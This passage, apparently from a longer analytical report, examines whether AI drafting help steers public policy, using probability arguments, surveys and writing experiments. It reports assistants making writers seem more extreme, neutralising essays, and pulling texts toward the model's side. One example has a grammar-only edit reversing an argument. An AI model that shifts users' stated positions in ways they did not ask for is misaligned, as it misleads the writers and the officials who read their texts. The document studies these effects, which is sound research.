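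In the example, the association chose the position every letter took, so the model had no influence on that position. The model may still influence the rule. Without it, the association would have sent 10,000 copies of one form letter, which officials can recognise and group together. If officials mistake the varied letters for a broad public outcry and the agency weakens the rule, part of the change is due to the AI system. If industries did this often enough, the average position of many rules would move, which would be directional influence.

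This would still not be steering as defined here, because the people who asked for the text chose its goal. So checking who is behind each comment would help against the association, but making the model politically neutral would not, since a neutral model that follows instructions would write the same letters. It would become steering if the model consistently added demands that its users had not made and regulators adopted those demands.

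### When choosing words is choosing policy

All of this assumes that one can separate a text's position from its wording, and a lawyer might reply that in legislation the words are the policy. Changing "shall" to "may" turns a company's duty to report accidents into a choice. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Because of that one-digit difference, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. On this view, anyone who lets a chatbot choose the words has let it make policy, so widespread drafting help is widespread influence.

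The objection is right about these examples, and they already count as influence under the definitions. The test is to give both versions of a text to people who don't know which one involved a model, and have them score each on the stated scale. Replacing "shall" with "may" removes a duty, so the score falls, and that is influence even though only one word changed. Replacing "utilize" with "use" a hundred times doesn't change the score. Some word choices are policy choices but many are not, so the amount of wording that came from a model is weak evidence of how many policy choices it includes.

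Some examples in local officials' chat logs come closer to influence. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham, Washington, supported a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe that wanted to hire a coordinator for crime victims. An assistant to the mayor gave ChatGPT the state's request for proposals and asked for some facts about violence in native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the chatbot's output wholly or partly. But the mayor's office had decided to support the application before anyone used ChatGPT, and the letter would have supported it just as strongly if another writer had supplied the facts.

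A staff member in Everett, in the same state, asked ChatGPT to make a letter "a little more collaborative and less aggressive in tone". If the revision kept the same demand, only the tone changed. If it replaced a demand for an answer by Friday with an invitation to reply at any time, the position changed too. That would be influence in the direction the user chose, because the staff member had asked for a softer letter.

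The test can miss a real change if its scale is too coarse. A bill that drops its accident reports and adds a licence fee might stay at +1, even though companies would face quite different duties. Scoring each provision separately helps with this. It is harder to deal with scorers missing the same problems the drafter missed. Most readers would pass over the faulty definition of "state", and only someone who knows how federal programmes work would see that it excludes the capital.

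Wording can also influence people after the text is finished. A vivid phrase in a briefing memo can persuade a minister, and a vague one can give a court more discretion, even if the memo's scored position doesn't change. This influence has to be measured in the minister's decision or the court's ruling. Influence may also begin earlier, since the writer's own opinion can shift while she works with the words a model suggests.

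## Why a common sign proves little

A contract dated 1975 whose letters match the default font of a modern word processor is probably a forgery, because hardly anyone could have produced such a page in 1975. On a contract dated 2026 the same letters mean nothing. Forgers still use word processors, but so does everyone else. The main argument against treating AI-written policy text as evidence of AI influence has the same form:

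1. A sign supports a hypothesis only as far as the sign is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
2. Drafting help is now probable in policy texts whether or not AI systems steer policy.
3. So finding drafting help in policy texts hardly raises the probability that AI systems steer policy.

The first premise is ordinary probability theory. The second is a claim about how people in government work, and it is true of some kinds of evidence but not others.

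### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio,

L = P(sign if the hypothesis is true) / P(sign if the hypothesis is false)

A sign with a likelihood ratio L of 1 is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it has no bearing on the hypothesis. To update a probability, one converts it to odds, multiplies by L and converts the result back. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. With L = 19, the odds become 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

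The hypothesis is that a particular text is steered, meaning that an AI system moved its position as part of a pattern of such changes across many texts. The sign is wording that a detector attributes to a model, and the background rate is the share of comparable texts that show such wording without any AI influence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of policy texts are steered and that 95% of the steered ones show AI wording.

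| Background rate | L if AI wording is present | Probability of steering | L if AI wording is absent | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 16% | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 15% | 6.3 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.06% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.05% | 0.50 | 0.50% |

Counting texts gives the same results. Among 10,000 texts, 100 are steered, and 95 of those show AI wording. At a background rate of 15%, 1,485 of the 9,900 unsteered texts also show AI wording, so 95 of the 1,580 texts with AI wording are steered, or 6%. At a background rate of 90%, 8,910 unsteered texts show AI wording, so 95 of 9,005 are steered, or about 1%.

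Once drafting help is common, the absence of AI wording in a text is more informative than its presence. At a background rate of 90%, the presence of AI wording multiplies the odds of steering by only 1.06, while its absence halves them. But this depends heavily on the assumption that 95% of steered texts show AI wording, and a legislator who takes a revenue threshold from a chatbot's answer and writes the clause himself leaves none. If only 60% of steered texts showed it, then at a background rate of 50% its presence would multiply the odds by 1.2 and its absence by 0.8, so both would be weak evidence.

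### How common the sign is

At the rates detectors find today, the ratio can be well above 1. About 15% of British ministerial statements in early 2026 had at least one flagged paragraph, which, with the invented 95%, gives a ratio of 6.3. The ratio is much higher for the AI-related Federal Register documents in which Atkinson and O'Bryan found no signal. If the background rate there is at most 3.4%, a notice that did show AI wording would have a ratio of at least 28, enough to raise a suspicion from 1% to 22%. Someone who argues from frequency alone would have to accept that notice as fairly strong evidence of steering.

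Drafting help in the broad sense is far more common than AI wording. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. Among those working in legislation and governance, 51% in the UK, 57% in seven EU countries, 68% in the United States and 96% in South Africa had used some form of AI at work. These groups are small, with roughly 40 to 85 people each, who came from an online platform whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

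Several people usually work on a policy text, which raises the chance that at least one of them uses AI. If three people each have an independent 51% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Even if steering always required such a person, learning that one was involved would multiply the odds of steering by only about 1.13.

So the second premise holds when the sign is that somebody involved in a text uses AI, but not when it is AI wording in a series of documents where such wording is rare. A sceptic therefore can't use the survey figures to dismiss the result when a detector flags one of these documents.

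### Use has no direction

The argument can still hold if it doesn't depend on frequency. The example started from the assumption that 1% of the texts were steered, so the only open question was which ones. AI wording makes some texts more suspect and others less, but the number of steered texts stays at 100.

Whether chatbots steer officials' positions is a separate question from how many officials draft with them. If the popular chatbots leaned towards light regulation of AI and pulled their users' texts that way, officials would have much the same reasons to use them as if the chatbots had no effect on anyone's position. With the same officials and workload, about the same share of texts would therefore show AI wording in either case. The likelihood ratio of that share is close to 1, whether the share is 5% or 90%. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about positions, which a count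 of AI-written texts doesn't provide.

Esnaashari and colleagues' results fit the explanation that people use AI because it is convenient. In the EU, 65% of their respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI. Over 70% of the users wrote emails with it, more than half used it to read or edit documents, and around 80% reported that it made them more productive. People would use a chatbot in these ways even if its output favoured no position on AI policy.

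AI use might still differ somewhat between the two worlds. A company that wanted to steer legislators could hand out free licences, and a chatbot that agrees with its users might be both popular and persuasive. Either would make heavy use a little more probable in the world with steering. But if officials noticed that a chatbot leaned one way, some would avoid it. Companies also give away software to win customers, so even a wave of free licences would have a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

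An unexpectedly high count would not settle whether AI steered any of the texts either. If 15% of texts show AI wording, the background rate may be 15% with no steering, or it may be 14.2% with 1% of texts steered, if 95% of the steered texts show the wording. Nobody knows the background rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The choice of baseline year alone changes the British estimate by a percentage point.

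### More use leaves more room for influence

Use does affect how large an influence could be, and this is the best reason to take the counts seriously. Suppose a drafter's own position on a 100-point policy scale is z and the model's leaning is m. If she uses the model, a fraction p of the gap between them, the pass-through, reaches the final text. Its position becomes z + p × (m − z). A text that she writes without the model stays at z. If a is the share of all texts exposed to the model, the average shift over all texts is

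D = a × p × g

where g is the average gap, m − z, among the exposed texts. Take an invented gap of 20 points and a pass-through of 0.1. At 15% exposure the average shift is 0.3 points, and at 90% it is 1.8 points. If either the pass-through or the gap is zero, the shift is zero even when a model has drafted every text.

The formula separates the probability of steering from the damage it could do. Imagine someone who sees one chance in ten that p × g is 2 points and nine chances in ten that it is zero. Her expected shift is 0.03 points at 15% exposure and 0.18 points at 90%. The rise in use leaves her probability that the chatbots shift positions at all at one in ten, but it makes the expected shift six times as large, which gives her a better reason to pay for experiments on writers and tests of models.

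A detector's count is a poor measure of exposure, a, because it misses advice that leaves no wording behind. Survey figures may be closer. Multiplying averages also works only if pass-through and gap are unrelated. Suppose half the drafters are 40 points from the model and ignore it completely, while the other half already agree with it and would have followed it a fifth of the way. The average gap is 20 and the average pass-through is 0.1, so at full exposure the formula gives a shift of 2 points when the actual shift is zero. If drafters only discounted advice they found extreme, the formula would still overstate the shift, but by less.

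Gaps between drafters and the model can also cancel out. If half the drafters are 20 points below the model's leaning and half are 20 points above it, the average gap and the average shift are both zero. With a pass-through of 0.1, every text still moves 2 points towards the model. That influence would have no overall direction, but it would make a legislature's proposals more alike.

### What a high background rate can hide

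A ratio of 1.06 should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability of steering, so someone who puts it at 40% should move to 41%. The ratio is not evidence against steering. "Everyone uses it" is a fair reply to a person who cites AI wording as proof, but it shouldn't reassure someone who is worried for other reasons, such as how a model answers questions about AI regulation.

A common sign also makes real cases harder to find. In the invented pile of 10,000 texts, an investigator who reads only those with AI wording has to read about 6 for every steered one if the background rate is 5%, and about 95 if it is 90%. Flagging texts for AI wording is therefore a sensible way to choose which to examine closely while such wording is rare, but it is close to useless once nearly every text has some.

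Widespread use also makes it harder to detect influence by comparing assisted and unassisted texts. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, no comparison of smokers with non-smokers could show that smoking causes lung cancer. For policy texts, the problem becomes severe only when use is close to universal. Suppose chatbots move their users' texts by 2 points, positions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a researcher compares 10,000 texts. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically throws off the difference between assisted and unassisted texts, is 0.4 points if half the texts are assisted and 0.7 if 90% are, so she would probably detect the effect in either case. If 99% are assisted, the standard error is 2.0 points, as large as the effect.

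This calculation assumes that people who write with AI would otherwise take the same positions as people who write without it, which is probably false.

### People who like AI also use it more

Suppose 500 of 1,000 officials like AI and 500 don't. Three quarters of those who like it use chatbots, against one quarter of the others. On a scale where higher scores are better for AI developers, officials who like AI write texts that score 60 and the rest write texts that score 40, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users' texts then average 55 and the other texts 45. A researcher who compared the two averages would find a 10-point gap in favour of AI developers, though the pass-through is zero. This selection problem can just as easily hide influence. If the chatbots pulled their users' texts 10 points towards stricter rules, the two averages would be equal.

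In surveys, people who use AI tend to view it much more favourably than people who don't. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 to place themselves on a slider from 0 (language models will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used the models at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher than others of the same age, gender, education and politics. By comparison, men scored about 7 points higher than other respondents. Regular users' odds of being worried about the risks were about a third of other people's. Among public sector workers surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues, 75% of those who used AI were optimistic about it in their field, against fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

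Using AI may make people optimistic about it, or optimists may start using it sooner. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) describes an American survey from August 2024 in which users again expected better effects from AI, after adjustment for demographics and political ideology. As the paper points out, the result fits both explanations, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between them.

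The differences on regulation are smaller and less consistent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 1,320 American adults said in a June and July 2026 survey about how much the government has done to regulate AI. Heavy users are people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| AI use in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
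|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users are 8 points less likely than non-users to say there is too little regulation, but they are also less likely to say there is too much, and more of them are content with things as they are. A rough calculation that allows for the survey's weighting puts the margin of error on the 8-point gap at about nine points, so the gap could be chance. A survey in February and March found nearly the same gap, but most of the same people took part in both surveys. The gap between parties is much larger, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answering "too little".

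People's views on AI regulation are more closely tied to their general attitude toward AI than to whether they use it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 83% of people who expect AI to have a very negative impact think the government has done too little, compared with 43% of those who expect a very positive impact. An official's opinion of AI would therefore be a better guide to her views on regulation than her use of chatbots.

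Other surveys find links between AI use and views on particular policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can feel. Among AI researchers, the only significant link was between more use and greater support for developers who try to build such systems.

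Firms are closer to the people who lobby on AI policy. *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), a survey of managers in Danish firms, found that firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to oppose AI regulation. They were also more likely to express concern about AI, so enthusiasm for the technology may not fully explain their opposition. Firms that have built their work around AI may oppose regulation partly because they have more money to lose from new rules. If their lobbyists also draft with a chatbot, their submissions will combine AI wording with calls for light regulation, even if the chatbot influenced neither the firm's investment in AI nor its position on regulation.

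### When use itself changes opinions

Random assignment removes the selection problem, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They asked 504 of them to do three writing and reading tasks with ChatGPT and the other 537 to do them without it. Participants improved a rude email about a dispute at work, judged the persuasiveness of two essays for and against a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. Then they gave their views on AI and social policy.

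In the group without ChatGPT, 66.6% agreed that the government should limit the use of some forms of AI. Agreement was 8.3 percentage points lower in the ChatGPT group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points. The statement that AI poses a serious threat to humanity had 48.8% agreement in the group without ChatGPT and 10.2 points less in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group was also more likely to expect people like themselves to benefit from AI, and no more likely to fear losing their jobs to it.

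This experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim that using AI doesn't push policy in any particular direction. None of the tasks was about AI regulation, yet the people who did them with ChatGPT were less in favour of limits on AI. If officials responded the same way and their rules reflected the change, AI would be steering policy, because someone who asks for help with an email isn't asking for looser limits on AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite the experiment as a reason to think that a government's use of AI may indicate its attitude to AI.

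The exposure formula misses this effect because a chatbot with no leaning on AI policy could produce it simply by being useful. If half the members of a legislature used chatbots, and each responded as the participants did, support for limits would be about 4 points lower across the legislature than without chatbots. The experiment would be the evidence for such a shift, and the count of users would only help calculate its size.

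There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is as strong among officials. Participants answered the questions minutes after finishing the tasks, in a survey with a median length of 28 minutes, so the result may partly reflect a good impression that soon fades. Only 30% of them used ChatGPT at least weekly, whereas many legislative staff have now used chatbots for years and may have changed their minds long ago, or changed them back after seeing the mistakes. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the published study, likewise cautions that ChatGPT was still new to workplaces at the time. Officials also answer to a party, a minister and existing law, which don't constrain survey participants.

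The political effects only partly favored industry. The ChatGPT group placed itself about a third of a point further left on an 11-point scale and was more supportive of government-provided training. The journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), attributes this to concern for other people whom AI might harm. ChatGPT's assessments of the essays on basic income could also have contributed, because participants saw arguments about welfare in them before answering questions about it. That would be an effect of what the model wrote, whereas the change in views on AI limits looks more like an effect of finding the tool helpful.

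Other experiments give mixed support. In a November 2023 trial, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2024) found that people who had been shown a chatbot were considerably more supportive of government using AI for similar tasks. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment that assigned workers to either a human manager or an algorithm that handed out their tasks. The algorithm affected their performance and job satisfaction, but weeks later their views on using AI in public policy were no different. Information about AI did change those views. Being managed by an algorithm differs from getting help with an email, so the result doesn't refute Haslberger and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that every contact with AI makes people view it more favourably.

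The 2026 American survey figures offer a rough check on how much of the effect lasts. Heavy users and non-users differ by about 8 points in their support for regulation. The difference should be well over 8 points if regular use permanently lowered support by about 8 points and people who disliked regulation were also much more likely to become regular users. The countries and the questions are not the same, but the figures suggest that a lasting effect of that size and strong selection in the same direction are unlikely to both be present.

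## When writing help changes what the writer says

Haslberger and colleagues measured participants' opinions after they had used ChatGPT for tasks unrelated to AI policy. Other experiments compare what people write with a model's help to what they write without it. These experiments are the strongest evidence against treating drafting help as neutral, because the help often changed the strength of a text's argument and sometimes its position.

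A model can change a writer's position by amplifying it (making it more extreme), flattening it (making it neutral), or pulling the text towards the position the model tends to take, whatever the writer thinks. All three are influence, but they affect the average of many texts differently.

### Stronger versions of the writer's own view

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions from a list of 100, which included making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the UK for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Next, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on the same proposition,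 based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writers edited the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. Comparing the versions comes close to measuring influence directly, because each writer's own paragraph shows what she would have written without the model.

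Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Röttger and colleagues excluded the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would presumably not have used the AI version. In the remaining cases, readers judged writers with AI help 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. (An earlier version of the paper gives 4.3 and 7.4.) The gains in quality were larger, with readers rating the paragraphs about 9 points clearer and 23 points more informative.

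The less of their own text the writers supplied, the more the model changed how they came across. Readers rated 20 qualities on a 100-point scale. The average change was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, about 6 when it had to "improve" a finished paragraph, and 4.5 when it had to "rewrite" one. The three models changed nearly every quality in the same direction, so a writer could not avoid the problem by switching models.

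The study found amplification. The propositions were balanced between left-wing and right-wing views, but the main text gives no figure for a net shift to either side, so it is unclear whether the models also shifted writers left or right.

Part of the increase in extremity may come from tone. Readers' ratings of how extreme and how confident a writer seemed were strongly correlated (0.60, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A writer who says AI companies "must, without question" report serious accidents is asking for the same duty as one who says they "should probably" report them, but readers may rate the first writer as more extreme. This difference in tone wouldn't affect a bill, which either contains the duty or doesn't. It would matter in a reply to a public consultation, where officials may interpret strong language as strong opposition.

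Even if an AI paragraph is closer to what a writer really thinks, the model has still influenced what she says, because she would have sent a milder paragraph without it. People may understate their views when they write, and the model may correct this. In just over half of the cases where writers preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. But about 69% of writers objected to AI making them seem more extreme, compared with 45% who objected to it making them seem more moderate.

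### Essays that stop taking a side

An experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. A hundred people in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a chatbot and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. A larger OpenAI model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

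The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 people who used the chatbot heavily than among those who had no chatbot. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the essays written without a chatbot were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays were. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

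If the chatbot caused the difference, this is flattening. But Abdulhai and colleagues randomised who had access to the chatbot, and participants chose how heavily to use it. The other 28 people with access had it write less than 40% of their essay, and 12 of them refused to have it write any. People without a firm opinion may simply have been more willing to use it heavily.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of people have no view on money and happiness and would write a neutral essay with or without help. That would be 22 of the 55 people with access. If 18 of those 22 were among the 27 heavy users, 67% of heavy users would write neutral essays. This would account for almost all of the reported increase, even though the chatbot changed nobody's position. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid the problem.

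Still, flattening is plausible, and it need not conflict with what Röttger and colleagues found. Their models always received some form of the writer's opinion, which they could then amplify. Participants in the essay trial could give the chatbot only the question, and a model that has only the question may well present both sides. If so, an aide who tells a chatbot that her senator opposes licences for AI developers might get a stronger case against them than she would have written herself, while a colleague who just asks whether the state should require licences might get a memo that takes neither side. This is a guess, since neither study was designed to compare the two situations.

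### Towards the model's side

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested what models do to essays that already take a side. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. The students' own second drafts show how the essays would have changed without a model.

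To compare meanings, the researchers used a program that converts each essay into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar content. When students revised their essays, the numbers changed a little and in various directions. When the models revised the essays, the numbers changed much more and in much the same direction for every essay, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. From a qualitative reading of the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that this common direction was towards support for self-driving cars.

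One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Anthropic's Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also turned the student's objection into a question of timing by adding that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

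The same reversal in a law could change which side has to prove its case. Under one rule, a regulator may approve an AI system only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Under another, the regulator must approve it unless its risks outweigh its benefits. When nobody can tell which is greater, the system stays off the market under the first rule but is allowed on under the second.

This is a pull, and its subject, self-driving cars, is closer to AI policy than those of the other experiments. If officials asked for grammar corrections and their texts regularly came back more favourable to AI products, that would be steering as defined earlier. But the evidence that the essays moved in a particular direction is much weaker than the evidence that they changed. The program's numbers can reflect style as well as opinion, and the models replaced much of the students' vocabulary. The expert's comments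 also asked for changes of substance, which conflicted with an instruction to correct only the grammar. However, the comments don't explain the whole effect, since the models made the essays even more alike without them.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that writing help preserves what the writer says. The researchers found that the core content of more than 880,000 texts survived when models polished or rewrote them. The style became less varied, with differences in the complexity of people's writing falling by 21% to 50%. This is good reason to expect a typical proofread letter to keep its message, but it is less reassuring about any single clause, because an essay can keep its subject, its facts and most of its arguments while one comparison is reversed.

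Ordinary models also shift the views expressed in short political texts without being set up to do so. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research by Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), who had models from several companies turn people's writing on contested topics into improved social media posts. The models shifted the posts' views even when told to preserve the original meaning. Several moved posts in similar directions, towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

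This shift occurred without deliberate bias, which makes the student essays look less like an oddity of one dataset. The original writers had no chance to correct the new versions. Their corrections would have removed some of the shift, but probably not most of it, since writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77% of the models' paragraphs unchanged.

The researchers also simulated how such posts would spread through real networks of users on X and Facebook, and found that small shifts could add up to a change in public opinion. That result depends on their assumptions about how people respond to what they read, and few policy documents spread from user to user the way posts do.

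A company can change which way an AI model leans with one sentence in its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature on X that has Grok explain a post, and found that it was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The results of testing a model's leaning may therefore not hold for every product that uses the model, or for the same product after the company edits its instructions.

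### Suggestions with a built-in opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked participants to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant, deliberately set up to favour one side, suggested ways to continue their sentences. It changed both what participants wrote and what they thought afterwards, often without their noticing. According to AIhub, this was the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions.

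In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger study of the same idea in *Science Advances*. Scientific American describes it as building on the 2023 study, and the two teams overlap. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that they ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, using a purpose-built word processor. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some without help and others with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The biased suggestions moved people's attitudes towards that side.

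Both studies found that AI writing help shifted writers' own opinions as well as their text. For policy, the change in opinion could matter more. A lawyer can correct a clause before a bill goes to a vote, but a legislator who changed her mind while drafting the bill will still hold the new view when she votes on the next one.

But the experimenters chose the bias and made it strong enough to study. The results show what a company could do deliberately, or what might happen if a model had a strong bias that nobody had noticed. They don't show how much ordinary assistants change anyone's views on standardised tests, let alone on AI policy. The control group does rule out the explanation that people changed their minds just by writing an essay on the subject.

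### Why reading the draft does not undo the change

Kingsland's city manager defended his use of ChatGPT by saying that every ordinance gets human review. Writers in these experiments also reviewed the model's text, and most of them kept the changes. They may not have noticed them, or they may have accepted a little distortion in exchange for a clearer paragraph.

To find out which, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning. One warning said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before they edited the model's paragraph, and again before they chose between the two versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which version they preferred. Each group had about 150 to 190 people, so the study could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points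 in editing, but it would have detected a large one. Warnings also didn't protect participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments from biased suggestions.

One reason may be that a general warning doesn't tell a writer what is wrong with the paragraph in front of her. To find out, she would have to remember how strongly she felt before she read it, and compare.

In a further study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tried to fix the models instead. The models worked only from bullet points, which had produced the most amplification. Without a fix, they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the figure was 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

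Reranking worked better. The researchers trained one program to predict, from a finished paragraph, where readers would place the writer on the issue, and another to predict, from her bullet points, where they would place her if she wrote the paragraph herself. The model then produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted distance from the midpoint of 50 was closest to the writer's own. In measuring closeness, it weighted each point of added extremity at 0.688 and each point of added moderation at 0.448, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme.

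Suppose the program predicts that a writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points above the midpoint. One candidate scores 75, which is 5 points too extreme, so its penalty is 5 × 0.688, or 3.4. Another scores 64, which is 6 points too moderate, so its penalty is 6 × 0.448, or 2.7. The system picks the second, although the first is closer to her predicted score. The repair therefore introduces a slight bias toward moderation.

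Reranking cut the amplification by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Writers had liked how confident and clear the AI paragraphs made them seem, and reranking weakened both effects. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

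A model can affect what a person writes before there is a draft to edit, so better editing would not catch everything. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant of the kind that Jakesch and colleagues had used. They also interviewed 19 people, playing back a recording of each person's session and asking what they had been thinking at each point. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds. Writers often started reading it before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then spent much of their effort deciding whether they agreed with it, and the ideas they accepted became the starting point for what they wrote next. They felt in full control throughout because they could always change the text.

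Topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly. Writers were taking up ideas and putting them in their own words. But the assistant based its suggestions on what writers had already typed, so it would sometimes have suggested topics they were about to raise anyway, which may explain some of the link.

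The process is more like Lee Spell's later sessions in Kingsland, where ChatGPT offered to write a document and he typed "yes", than the work of a legislator who arrives with six pages of instructions. The study found a change in how people come up with ideas, which makes the assistant more likely to influence what they write. But because the study used a deliberately opinionated assistant, it can't show how strong that influence is in everyday software.

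### What each change does to an average

Amplification, like a pull, can shift the average position of many texts. It pushes people on opposite sides in opposite directions, but these shifts cancel out only when the two sides are equally large.

Suppose 70% of the people who write to a regulator about AI score +10 on a scale where positive numbers mean stricter rules, and the other 30% score −10. Their average is

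0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = +4

If a chatbot stretches every view by a factor of 1.3, the scores become +13 and −13, and the average is

0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × (−13) = +5.2

The average has moved 1.2 points towards stricter rules, though the chatbot treated both sides alike and has no opinion on AI policy. The factor of 1.3 is invented.

The next table applies all three changes to groups with different majorities. Flattening multiplies every score by 0.7. The pull moves every text's score a tenth of the way towards −20, the model's lean, as in the earlier pass-through calculation.

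| Writers at +10 and at −10 | Average without a model | Amplified | Flattened | Pulled towards −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | +4.0 | +5.2 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 30% and 70% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 | −5.6 |

Amplification moves a group's average towards the side with more writers, and flattening moves it towards the side with fewer. The pull moves the average towards lighter rules in all three groups, and it is the only effect that changes the average when the two sides are equal. A researcher who saw only a group where most writers wanted lighter rules could easily mistake amplification for a pull, since both make that group's average more negative.

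Which way chatbots shift the comments on an AI rule therefore depends on who writes them. If most comments come from members of the public, and most of those people want a stricter rule, chatbots would make the comments as a whole seem even more strongly in favor of one. If most come from companies that oppose the rule, the same chatbots would have the opposite effect. Testing the models for political bias would not reveal either effect.

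How much this matters depends on what officials do with the texts. If they count comments for and against a rule, amplification and flattening by a fixed factor won't change the result, because every writer stays on the side where she started. Even strong amplification would only make both sides sound angrier. A pull can move people to the other side if they start close to neutral. With a pass-through of a tenth and a model at −20, someone who scores +1 without the model scores −1.1 with it. On a question where many people are nearly undecided, even a weak pull could change the majority.

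### Professionals and officials

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and people might take more care over work that affects their reputation. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues can see who wrote each one. Pangram, the commercial detector that Atkinson and O'Bryan used on government documents, nevertheless classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated.

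The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human-written and one classified as entirely AI-written. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. That is a gap of 0.3 points, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point. The AI-written reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and less likely to comment on the clarity of the writing.

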